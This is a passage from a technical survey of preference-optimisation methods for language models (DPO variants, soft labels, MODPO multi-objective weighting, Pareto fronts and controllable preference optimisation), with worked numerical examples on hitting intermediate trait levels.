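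Linear smoothing was also the most accurate on average at predicting which answer the rater would prefer. On Plasma Plan, DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar kinds of pairs to 62% on pairs with GPT-4's answers and 66% on pairs with GPT-3.5's. GDPO's accuracy fell less. For these models, predicting which of two answers people prefer is evidently a separate skill from writing answers that a judge likes.

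Soft labels can be used in the same two ways in IPO. Linear IPO changes the target margin from 1/(2β) to (2p̂ − 1)/(2β). At β = 1 and with equal starting shares, this raises the winner's share to 62% for a label of 1.0 but only 55% for a label of 0.7. Geometric IPO keeps the original target and multiplies the squared error by (2p̂ − 1)², so the winner's share ends at 62% for both labels. On Anthropic Harmless, geometric IPO won 87% of comparisons, linear IPO 82% and ordinary IPO 80%, so using the label to weight the error again gave a higher win rate than using it to set the target.

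### Other sources of weights and margins

More recent methods differ over which pairs to emphasize. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (MADPO; Rho, 2025) first trains a reward model and uses its reward gap for each pair as the strength of the preference. It then amplifies weak preferences and dampens strong ones, the opposite of what ODPO and GDPO do, on the reasoning that obvious pairs encourage overfitting while the model can still learn from subtle ones.

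MADPO multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight, chosen so that the policy's optimal reward gap is c times the reward model's. The coefficient c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. If annotators prefer one answer 55% of the time, the reward gap between the two answers is 0.2. With c = 4, the policy learns a gap of 0.8, as if 69% of annotators preferred that answer. This assumes that the data contains votes for both answers in proportion to annotators' preferences. When a pair has only one label, multiplying its loss by a positive number changes the speed of training, but the loss is still minimized at an infinite gap.

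Rho fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TL;DR and used a language model to judge 1,000 pairs of summaries. Against DPO, MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch of training pairs, the difference was 2 to 11 points. Most of the gain came from amplifying weak preferences. A version that only amplified weak preferences scored 80 to 83 points against the untrained model, compared with 48 to 52 for a version that only dampened strong ones and 42 to 45 for DPO.

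Paying less attention to weak preferences and paying more attention to them both improve on DPO, which is odd, especially as Amini and colleagues also used TL;DR. Weak labels may sometimes record an arbitrary choice and sometimes a small but real difference. Ignoring weak pairs would help in the first case, and amplifying them would help in the second. Rho's baselines didn't include ODPO or GDPO, so the experiment doesn't show which approach suits this dataset. Amplification carries an extra risk for a developer worried about overshoot, since it would turn a slight preference for gushing replies over warm ones into a clear preference.

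Other methods ignore labelled strength. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2026) sets the margin according to the policy's own mistakes. It builds on SimPO, the DPO variant that averages over tokens. The extra margin is zero if the policy already separates a pair by more than the average gap in the current batch. If the gap is smaller than average or has the wrong sign, the margin grows with the shortfall, which strengthens the gradient on that pair.

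On AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO on all four starting models, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. The largest gain was on the Llama 3 8B base model, from 22.0% to 26.4%, where DPO scored 18.2%. The evidence for individual parts of the design is less consistent. On the Llama 3 instruct model, removing the rule that gives well-separated pairs a zero margin raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6% but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, from 7.2 to 6.7.

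Deng and colleagues also wanted to improve ranking accuracy. AMaPO averaged 58.6% on a ranking benchmark for the Llama 3 base model, compared with 54.6% for DPO. But ranking accuracy doesn't measure how close a model's degree of preference is to a target level. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) likewise derives a coefficient for each pair from the policy's own probabilities, to correct an imbalance between the gradients on the chosen and rejected answers.

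DPL, the method that Nath and colleagues propose, also considers how good each answer is on its own. For UltraFeedback, it classes an answer as acceptable if GPT-4 gave it at least 7 out of 10 and as rejected if the score was below 4. When two acceptable answers have nearly equal scores, DPL drops the comparison and trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. When both answers are bad, it only lowers the probability of the worse answer. Unlike a comparison, these absolute scores can show that an answer is already good enough. They measure overall quality, however, so a developer would need a similar threshold for warmth or length.

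Training methods also have to convert labels such as "slightly better" into numbers, but annotators who choose these labels don't indicate how far apart the numbers should be. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses evenly spaced margins by default, so each step from one degree of preference to the next counts equally. With ODPO's logarithmic offset, each additional point on the scale adds less than the one before.

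### Why strength can't mark a middle level

In all of these methods, the label determines which answer training favours, and the strength only changes how much. A soft label runs from 0.5 to 1, and even a negative offset still slightly favours the preferred answer. If every label favours the warmer reply, no choice of strengths will make the model prefer a warm reply to a gushing one.

Strengths can still make overshooting less severe. Take the neutral, warm and gushing replies again, with a reference model that gives them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer warm to neutral, but only 55% prefer gushing to warm. These figures imply rewards of 0, 2 and 2.2, which level off after the warm reply instead of rising evenly. Now suppose a second group of annotators wants moderate warmth. Of this group, 88% prefer warm to neutral, 88% prefer warm to gushing, and they split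 evenly between neutral and gushing. The implied rewards are 0, 2 and 0. The table shows the optimal policy for each group:

| Annotators | β | Neutral | Warm | Gushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly want more warmth | 1 | 11% | 68% | 21% |
| mostly want more warmth | 0.5 | 2% | 72% | 27% |
| mostly want more warmth | 0.1 | about 0 | 35% | 65% |
| want moderate warmth | 1 | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| want moderate warmth | 0.5 | 2% | 97% | 0.4% |
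| want moderate warmth | 0.1 | about 0 | about 100% | about 0 |

With evenly spaced rewards and the same reference model, the warm reply's share never rose above about 47%. The first group's graded preferences raise it to 72%, but this depends on the reference model seldom giving the gushing reply. If the reference model gave all three replies equally often, the gushing reply would be the most common at every β. Even when the reference model seldom gives the gushing reply, a small enough β makes that reply the most common again.

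For the second group, lowering β does the opposite and concentrates probability on the warm reply. The reward is now highest for the reply the developer wants, so stronger training moves the model towards it from both the neutral and the gushing side. The developer doesn't need to know how strong the preferences are, because two binary labels, warm over neutral and warm over gushing, are enough to make DPO favour the warm reply. DPO's tendency to go to an extreme then helps the developer, at least among these three replies.

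To teach a model to be warm without gushing, it is crucial to include pairs in which a warm reply is preferred to a gushing one. A dataset of only neutral and warm replies lacks such pairs, even if every pair has a strength label. LIFT-DPO supplied pairs of this kind for length.

### Ideal points

Psychologists describe preferences of this kind with the *ideal-point model*, proposed by Clyde Coombs, in which each person has a preferred point on a scale and chooses whichever option is closer to it. *PAL* (2024) applies the model to preference learning for language models, where the preferred point is unknown and has to be inferred from people's comparisons. A choice is more predictable when one option is much closer to that point than the other.

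The three replies score 0, 5 and 10 on the ten-point warmth scale. A simple version gives each reply a reward of −|s − a|, where s is the reply's warmth and a is the annotator's ideal warmth. An annotator with an ideal of 5 prefers the warm reply to both others. An annotator with an ideal of 8 prefers the gushing reply, which is 2 points away, to the warm one, which is 3 away. This reward works in the Bradley–Terry formula without changes.

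Binary choices can locate an annotator's ideal without strength labels. The annotator prefers whichever reply is closer to their ideal, so each choice shows which side of the midpoint between the two replies the ideal is on. If they prefer a reply at 5 to one at 10, their ideal is below 7.5, and if they prefer 5 to 0, it is above 2.5. If they also prefer 5 to both 3 and 7, it is between 4 and 6. Choices are unreliable when the ideal is near the midpoint, so a real estimate would need repeated comparisons.

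An ideal-point model can also represent disagreement that an averaged label hides. Suppose half of the annotators have an ideal of 2 and prefer neutral to warm, while the other half have an ideal of 8 and prefer gushing to warm. Every pair of replies then splits 50 to 50, and GDPO would learn nothing from the averaged labels. Separate ideal points would show two groups with clear but different preferences. The developer would still have to decide which group to please, and setting the target at 5 would give each group a reply it likes less than one of the extremes.

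All of this assumes that the replies differ only in warmth and that someone can measure it. In ordinary data, gushing replies may also be longer or less accurate, and an annotator who rejects one may be objecting to its length.

### Answers written at graded levels

Synthetic answers can isolate the attribute. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3 405B, a large open model, to rewrite Reddit comments at several levels of one attribute while keeping the content and all other attributes the same. They did this for 19 attributes, including formality, humour, empathy and verbosity. Rewriting can also supply examples at levels that people seldom write, which matters when the target level is one of them.

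Li and colleagues used only the order of the levels in these rewrites. For each attribute, they trained a small model on pairs, using the standard Bradley–Terry loss, to give the version with more of the attribute a higher score. These models measure how formal or humorous a comment is, and the researchers used them to help predict which comments 45 Reddit communities would vote up. They didn't train a language model to write at a chosen level.

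A developer could label the same kind of rewrites by how close they are to a target level. Suppose each answer exists at five levels of warmth and the target is level 3. Under the rule "warmer is better", the warmer answer is preferred in all ten pairs. Under the rule "closer to 3 is better", the warmer answer is preferred in four pairs, the less warm answer is preferred in four, and two are ties. A DPO run on the eight pairs without ties would favour level 3, because level 3 is preferred in all four of its comparisons.

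PrefPalette's weak point is that it assumes each rewritten text has the requested level, but language models often miss a requested intensity. If users find the rewriting model's level 3 gushing, training will target the wrong intensity. To check for this, the developer would need people to score a sample of the rewrites before training, and then score the trained model's answers on the same scale.

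## Weighting two objectives inside the DPO loss

Many developers have two sets of ordinary comparisons that favour opposite behaviour, rather than labels built around a target level. When a user asks for someone's private details, for example, annotators who judge helpfulness prefer the answer that supplies them, while annotators who judge harmlessness prefer a refusal. A developer who wants something in between can give each objective a weight and train on the weighted sum. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which does this with a DPO-style loss and no reinforcement learning.

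### From the weighted sum to a margin

Let r₁ be a reward for helpfulness with weight w, and r₂ a reward for harmlessness with weight 1 − w. The developer wants the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

This is the usual KL-regularised objective with a weighted sum as the reward, so its solution has the usual form. Taking logarithms gives

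$$w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The helpfulness labels depend on r₁ alone, so the next step is to solve for it:

$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{1}{w}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)\right]$$

As in DPO, Z(x) cancels from the difference between two answers' rewards. Put the trainable policy in place of π*, put a learned reward model r̂₂ in place of r₂, and maximise the likelihood of the helpfulness labels:

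$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big[u - (1-w)\big(\hat r_2(x,y_w)-\hat r_2(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)\right]$$

As before, u is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The average runs over the helpfulness pairs only. (The subscript in y_w marks the winner and has nothing to do with the weight.)

At the optimum, u equals the gap in the weighted sum. The term with r̂₂, which Zhou and colleagues call the margin, is the harmlessness part of that gap. Subtracting it leaves w times the helpfulness gap, and dividing by w recovers the helpfulness gap itself, which the Bradley–Terry model uses to predict the labels. When w = 1, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

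When w = 0.5 and the more helpful answer in a pair scores 2 points lower on harmlessness, the loss on that pair starts at only 0.13, because the margin already accounts for the label. If the more helpful answer scores 2 points higher on harmlessness, the loss starts at 2.13 and the gradient is more than seven times as strong. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the more helpful answer is also the safer one. Training can even reverse the helpfulness label on the first pair. If 73% of annotators prefer the more helpful answer, the helpfulness gap is 1 and the weighted gap is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the best policy makes that answer less likely than the reference model did.

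R-DPO, the length-regularised loss from the section on answer length, is a special case. If r̂₂ is minus the number of tokens, the margin becomes R-DPO's length term with α = (1 − w)/w, and the KL coefficient becomes β/w.

Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same optimum as multi-objective RLHF, which trains a reward model for each objective and runs reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. The proof assumes that the helpfulness labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that there are enough of them to determine the preference probabilities. It also assumes that r̂₂ is accurate, the policy can represent the solution, and training reaches the minimum. The weight w must be positive because the loss divides by it.

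Without enough labels, the two-answer problem returns. If a pair has only one helpfulness label, the margin changes how far u must move before the loss is small, but, like ODPO's offset, it does not set a value of u at which training stops.

The method handles numerical scores better. It needs comparisons for only one objective, and Zhou and colleagues show that even those can be labelled at random if the whole weighted reward goes into the margin. If each pair receives both labels equally often, the loss is lowest when u equals the margin, so the target is finite. If each pair is labelled only once, a flexible enough policy could still memorise the random labels.

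### The safety and question-answering experiments

For the safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Each pair has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They first ran ordinary DPO on the harmlessness labels and used the resulting model's implicit reward as r̂₂. They then trained on the helpfulness labels, with w from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and β at 0.1 and 0.5. For w = 0, where the MODPO loss isn't defined, they used the model trained on the harmlessness labels.

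In the main test, two existing reward models relabelled the pairs and also scored the trained models' answers, so the team knew the true rewards. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF at both values of β. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, while RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily leads to refusals, which are harmless. MODPO's lead was larger at β = 0.5, though its models had moved a little further from the reference model. MODPO also beat two extensions of DPO that need less compute, one that adds weighted losses and another that averages the parameters of two trained models (covered in "Setting the level after training").

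In the experiments with the original human labels, the team measured win rates against the starting model, using GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness, GPT-4 to judge harmlessness, and no human judges. MODPO again had the better front.

The second task was to fine-tune LLaMA 7B to answer questions at length from Wikipedia passages. One objective was overall human preference, weighted at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1, and the other was relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO's front was better than RLHF's for all three pairs of objectives, most clearly for relevance and factuality. The team scored answers with reward models that were also used in training, so the result shows that MODPO optimised those scores better, but is weaker evidence that readers would prefer its answers. At low weights on overall preference, some models learned to copy passages from the source, which avoids factual errors and omissions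 without producing a better answer.

The saving in computation is large:

| GPU hours to train one language model | MODPO | Multi-objective RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

A developer needs one training run per weight, so the saving applies to every point on the front. The method also requires a margin reward model, but the same model works for every weight.

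These results don't show how closely a weight controls the outcome. Zhou and colleagues tested models every tenth of a pass through the data and, to make the plots clearer, left out results that weren't on any front. The plots therefore show good trade-offs that each weight can produce, but not the spread of results a developer would get from one weight and a fixed length of training. The plotted scores are also averages, so an intermediate score could come from moderate answers or from a mixture of refusals and full compliance.

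The printed examples include both a real intermediate answer and a reply that combines the two extremes. When asked for the home address of the Secretary of State, the model trained at w = 1 gave a name and a residential address, the one at w = 0.1 refused, and the one at w = 0.4 gave an office address. When asked how to sell drugs, the w = 0.4 model declined in its first clause and then offered advice on doing it successfully.

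### Mixing the data or adding the losses

The weighted-loss baseline in those experiments needs no separate reward model. It trains on both sets of pairs at once and minimises

$$w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{helpfulness pairs}) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{harmlessness pairs})$$

A developer can get the same expected loss per pair by mixing the datasets, drawing a share w of the training pairs from the helpfulness data and the rest from the harmlessness data. The two methods differ only in sampling noise and in how many times each pair repeats.

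Neither scheme has to produce MODPO's policy. Consider two answers, A and B, that annotators have compared on both objectives. If p₁ is the share who prefer A for helpfulness and p₂ the share who prefer it for harmlessness, the weighted losses are lowest when

$$\sigma(u) = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$$

MODPO's optimum is instead

$$u = w\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + (1-w)\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

The first formula averages probabilities and the second averages log-odds. The table shows how often the trained policy gives A when 20% of annotators prefer it for harmlessness, with equal weights, β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time:

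| Prefer A for helpfulness | Weighted losses | MODPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 60% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 60% | 94% |

A near-unanimous preference can overwhelm a moderate preference on the other side when the rewards are weighted, but it has limited influence when the losses are weighted, because a probability can't go above 1. Which is better depends on whether near-unanimity means that the difference matters a great deal or only that it is easy to see.

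Adding losses does have one advantage, which is that it can limit overshoot. If A has a single helpfulness label in its favour and B a single harmlessness label, the weighted losses balance at σ(u) = w. At w = 0.3 and β = 1, the policy then gives A 30% of the time, whereas DPO on either label alone would go to an extreme. This result depends heavily on β, though. At β = 0.1, the same weight gives A only 0.02% of the time, because dividing by a small β magnifies any imbalance.

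The two labels must also apply to the same pair of answers. Safety data often consists of dangerous requests, and helpfulness data of ordinary ones. A sufficiently flexible policy could then fit each set completely, and w would only affect how fast it learned each one. In a real model, w still affects the result because the parameters are shared and training is limited, but no formula gives the resulting degree of preference.

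Zhou and colleagues suggest that adding losses did worse in their experiment partly because the model learned from two noisy sets of preferences at once, whereas MODPO uses them in separate stages. They didn't test this explanation.

### How the shape of the rewards sets the middle

In the earlier example, some quality has three levels and the developer wants level 2. One objective rewards more of the quality, giving levels 1, 2 and 3 rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The other rewards less of it, giving them 2, 1 and 0. With equal weights, the combined reward is 1 at every level. Only the KL penalty is then left to optimise, so training returns the reference model. At any other weight, the combined reward rises or falls in even steps, so an end level scores highest. Changing w in this example therefore only does what changing β or reversing the labels would do with a single objective.

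Now let each objective have diminishing returns, so that the first gives the levels 0, 1.5 and 2 and the second gives them 2, 1.5 and 0. At equal weights the combined rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1, and level 2 is best. If both objectives have accelerating returns instead, with 0.5 for the middle level, the combined rewards are 1, 0.5 and 1, and level 2 is worst. The table gives the percentage of answers at levels 1, 2 and 3 with a uniform reference model and β = 0.25:

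| Weight on "more" | Even steps | Diminishing returns | Accelerating returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33, 33, 33 | 11, 79, 11 | 47, 6, 47 |
| 0.6 | 12, 27, 61 | 4, 73, 22 | 16, 5, 79 |
| 0.75 | 2, 12, 87 | 1, 50, 50 | 2, 2, 96 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 98 | 0, 12, 88 | 0, 0, 100 |

All three policies in the first row have an average level of 2, but the share of answers at level 2 ranges from 6% to 79%. The weights are the same in each case, so the difference comes from the curvature of the rewards. With diminishing returns, the middle level has the highest combined reward at every weight between 0.25 and 0.75. Stronger training increases its share, which reaches 99% at β = 0.1 and equal weights. Even with a non-uniform reference, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, equal weights and β = 0.25 put 80% of answers at level 2.

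The strength of a preference couldn't mark a middle level when every label favoured more, but it is useful here. With diminishing returns of this size, 82% of annotators who want more prefer level 2 to level 1, but only 62% prefer level 3 to level 2. Equal steps between levels would give 73% for both comparisons. If the data contains one label per pair and the labels always agree with the direction of the objective, it doesn't show that difference. A reward model might recover the difference from similar pairs with different labels, but adding the losses would produce a tie on every pair. When the vote shares are available, adding the losses puts 71% of answers in the middle at equal weights, compared with 79% for MODPO.

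Equal weights can also favour one objective when the two rewards have different scales. Doubling the second objective's evenly spaced rewards to 4, 2 and 0 puts 87% of answers at level 1 under equal weights, and the developer needs a weight of two-thirds on the first objective to restore the tie. Under Bradley–Terry, the rewards double if annotators prefer the lower of two neighbouring levels 88% of the time instead of 73%. The objective with more consistent labels therefore has more influence than its nominal weight alone would give it.

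### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can miss

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, and proposes changing the weights during training. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also calls this problem well known. But whether a front has non-convex parts depends on whether the policy may randomise.

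In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that maximizing a weighted sum of objectives can miss Pareto-optimal policies if a policy must always take the same action in the same situation. If a policy may choose at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum for some set of positive weights. Language models ordinarily sample their answers, so the second case applies to them.

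In the earlier example, where answers score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), alternating equally between the two extremes averages (5, 5), so the balanced answer isn't Pareto-optimal for a model that may randomise. If the balanced answer scored (6, 6), no mixture would beat it, and a weighted sum would select it at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes more generally that the policies found with linear weights are enough if either the user's trade-off is linear or policies may randomise.

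That is reassuring only if users care about averages, because someone who receives one reply may still prefer the (4, 4) answer to a random draw from the extremes.

Replacing the weighted sum with a curved function of the averages doesn't solve this. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for any function that always rewards improvement, some optimal policy mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. With two objectives, alternating between two fixed ways of answering can be optimal.

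Qiu and colleagues favour one such function, *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which measures how far each objective falls short of its best possible value, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and minimises the largest result. It gives better control over averages than a weighted sum does. In their example, one action has rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 on the two objectives, and the other has 0.8 and 0.2. Maximising a weighted sum selects a single action unless the weights are equal, in which case every mixture of the two scores the same. Under Tchebycheff scalarisation, a weight of 0.7 on the first objective leads the policy to take the action with the higher reward on that objective about 70% of the time.

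Whether this function favors moderate replies depends on where it is applied. Applied to the averages of the three answers above, it prefers alternation, with shortfalls of 5 and 5, to the balanced answer, with shortfalls of 6 and 6. Applied as a reward for each reply, it prefers the balanced answer, because each extreme reply has a shortfall of 10 on one side. Scoring each reply this way also favors the middle level when the original rewards are evenly spaced and opposed. At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall gives the three levels scores of −1, −0.5 and −1, and at β = 0.25 the middle level's share is again 79%. The developer's choice of a curved formula supplies the missing curvature, but the formula requires scores with a meaningful best value, which comparisons alone don't provide.

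Training may also fail to find policies that are reachable in theory, because a neural network can't adjust each answer's probability independently. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that two existing algorithms, tested on weighting training data for several language-model objectives, explored the Pareto front very irregularly when they used linear weights. It attributes this to the non-convexity of neural-network training.

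### Why evenly spaced weights give uneven results

Even when training works perfectly, raising a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 can have a far larger effect than raising it from 0.9 to 1. With the evenly spaced rewards and β = 0.25, the first change raises the average level from 2.00 to 2.48, and the second raises it from 2.96 to 2.98.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive a formula for this effect. For a single prompt, the speed at which the optimal policy moves along the front as w changes is

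$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\big(r_1-r_2\big)$$

The formula describes the KL-regularised optimum, so it also applies to MODPO. The variance is over the answers the policy gives at that weight, so changing w has a strong effect while the policy still gives a mixture of answers and little effect when nearly all its answers are of the same kind. The square root varies only between 0.71 and 1. A small β makes the steep part steeper. At β = 0.05, a weight of 0.4 gives an average level of 1.02 and a weight of 0.6 gives 2.98, so almost the whole range lies between these two weights. With diminishing returns, the same β flattens the response near the middle, and every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 puts at least 99% of answers at level 2.

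SURF chooses weights to correct for the uneven speed. It trains models at evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between their scores, and uses these to estimate how far along the front each weight lies. It then adjusts the weights so that the models should be equally spaced, continues training, and repeats. A developer can also request a particular position, such as one-third of the way along the front.

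Jiang and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used reinforcement learning to balance summary quality against faithfulness to the post. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring models was 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 2.9, but that figure is very uncertain because its standard deviation across evaluation batches was 5.4. The standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, a steadier measure of unevenness, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

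### Methods that choose or mix the weights during training

With MODPO, the developer sets w before training, so a user can choose only among the models already trained. Two later methods offer less control than they appear to.

*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the weights automatically. For every pair, it writes three versions of the prompt, about helpfulness, correctness and following instructions, each with a score for that quality. It computes a SimPO-style loss for each version and takes a weighted sum of the three. To get a weight, it calculates the mean and variance of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in the two answers, then draws a random number from the normal distribution they define. It converts the three numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Draws of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would become weights of about 30%, 33% and 37%.

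The weights depend on the model's confidence and aren't set by the user. A developer could substitute fixed weights, since the weighting step is separate from the rest of the method. Even then, the algorithm as published keeps the same winner for a pair in all three versions of the prompt, so changing the weights can alter how much the model learns from each version but can't favour a more helpful answer over a more correct one.

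The evaluation measured overall quality. After training on HelpSteer2, a dataset with several scores per answer, Qwen2.5-14B won 63.9% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with AMoPO and 55.7% with MODPO, as judged by GPT-4o. Adapting the weights accounts for little of that lead, since AMoPO with fixed, equal weights won 63.6%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, adaptive weights raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 57.6% to 58.5% but lowered it on Arena-Hard from 65.2% to 64.4%. On the 32-billion-parameter model, they raised it by about four points on each test.

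Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Small-Scale Model Alignment*, replace pairs with lists of answers. For each objective, a probability distribution over the list records how good each answer is. A vector λ holds the objective weights, and the training target is the weighted average of the distributions:

$$p^{\lambda}(y_i\mid x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p^{(k)}(y_i\mid x)$$

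The loss makes the policy's implied distribution over the list, proportional to (π_θ/π_ref)^β, match this target. In an appendix, the same team shows that adding weighted listwise losses gives exactly this objective. The method thus averages probabilities, and with lists this can remove the middle. In the three-level example with even steps, the first objective puts 67% of its probability on level 3 and the second puts 67% on level 1, so their average has a peak at each end. These are the shares of answers at level 2 with equal weights, a uniform reference and β = 0.25:

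| What the method combines | Even steps | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (MODPO) | 33% | 79% |
| Pairwise DPO losses | 33% | 71% |
| Distributions over a list (λ-weighted) | 8% | 39% |

Sun and colleagues' equations don't support their claim that a user can change λ after training without changing the model's parameters, because the policy takes only the prompt as input. One of their options is to draw λ at random during training. Since the loss is linear in λ, its average over random draws equals the loss at the average λ, which weights every objective equally. Training this way therefore produces a single model with fixed, equal weights. To make the weights adjustable, the model would have to receive them as input, as in the methods in "Training one model that takes the weights as an input".

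To test the weights, Sun and colleagues trained a separate Llama 3.2 1B model for each fixed λ, using UltraFeedback's scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Four models were each trained on one quality, and a fifth weighted all four equally. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was between 45.4% and 46.0% for the single-quality models and 46.1% for the equally weighted one. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so these small differences don't show whether λ changed the qualities it was meant to control.

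## Stating a target score and penalising the distance from it

Objective weights trade one quality against another without setting a level of either. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, put the level itself in the prompt. A tag such as "Helpfulness: 3" goes in front of the user's question, and training favours answers that score close to 3 over answers that score as high as possible. LIFT-DPO did something similar for length, except that its prompts gave a maximum instead of a target. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, also treat control as a matter of reaching a target, though their method edits the model's internal representations. (Tags can also carry weights, as "Training one model that takes the weights as an input" explains.)

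### How the requested score decides the winner

Controllable preference optimisation (CPO) starts with supervised training on rated answers. Each example has one to three tags giving the answer's ratings for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, so an answer rated 3 for helpfulness may be tagged "Helpfulness: 3". The model learns to imitate the answer given the prompt and the tags.

The second stage is DPO, with the tags still in the prompt and the supervised model as the reference. Each prompt in the data has four answers from different models. CPO attaches a request to the prompt, gives each answer a reward that depends on the request, and builds pairs in which the answer with the higher reward wins. The reward is

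$$R = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the request includes objective } i\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here p_i is the answer's score on objective i and c_i is the requested score. λ_i is the penalty for each point of distance between them, and ω_i is the objective's weight. Guo and colleagues gave the three objectives equal weights and set λ to 0.5.

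Suppose answer A scores 5 for helpfulness and answer B scores 3, and they are equally honest and harmless. Only the helpfulness term then separates them:

| Requested helpfulness | Answer A (scores 5) | Answer B (scores 3) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | tie |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | B |

The same two answers, with the same scores, get opposite labels when the target changes from 5 to 3, whereas A would win every time if the rule were "more helpful is better". The model can learn both labels without contradiction because the prompt includes the requested target.

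The flip can fail when the answers differ in other ways. If A is also two points more honest and the prompt sets no honesty target, A gains 2 points for honesty and loses only 1 for missing the helpfulness target, so A wins even when that target is 3. This could happen often if the more helpful answers in the data also tend to be more honest. Adding an honesty target to the prompt or using a larger λ avoids the problem. As Guo and colleagues increased λ, control became stronger, while overall performance rose at first and then fell. They considered λ = 0.4 a good compromise.

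### A reward that peaks at the request

Take the three levels of some quality again, with a uniform reference model, λ = 1 and β = 0.5. If the target is level 2, the three levels have rewards of −1, 0 and −1. In the KL-regularised optimum, the factor exp(reward/β) is 0.135 for the outer levels and 1 for the middle one, which gives the middle level 1/1.27, or 79%, of the probability. Other targets work the same way:

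| Target | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

With evenly spaced "higher is better" rewards and the same reference model, the middle level's share was never more than a third. With the distance reward, its share rises as β falls, from 58% at β = 1 to 96% at β = 0.25. The result hardly changes if the reference model prefers level 1, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the middle level still gets 80% at β = 0.5. Only the ratio λ/β matters, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving β.

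These figures are for training that maximises the reward itself. CPO uses the reward only to choose a winner, so it discards the size of the difference. With consistent labels, DPO's optimum is still an extreme, but that extreme is now an answer at the requested level, so longer training doesn't push the policy past the target.

However, the data may not contain an answer with the target score. If the request is 2 and the four available answers score 4, 4, 5 and 5, a 4 is preferred even though it is two points too high. Pairing a 4 with a 5 correctly teaches the model that the 4 is better here, but doesn't show it an answer that scores 2. The model has to learn how to write one from the supervised stage or from other prompts.

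*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by taking its target scores from the answers themselves. It penalises the squared distance from the target with the term −(g − r)², where g is the requested score and r is the answer's score. Each pair appears twice in training, once with the winner's score as the target and once with the loser's, so one of the two answers always matches the request exactly.

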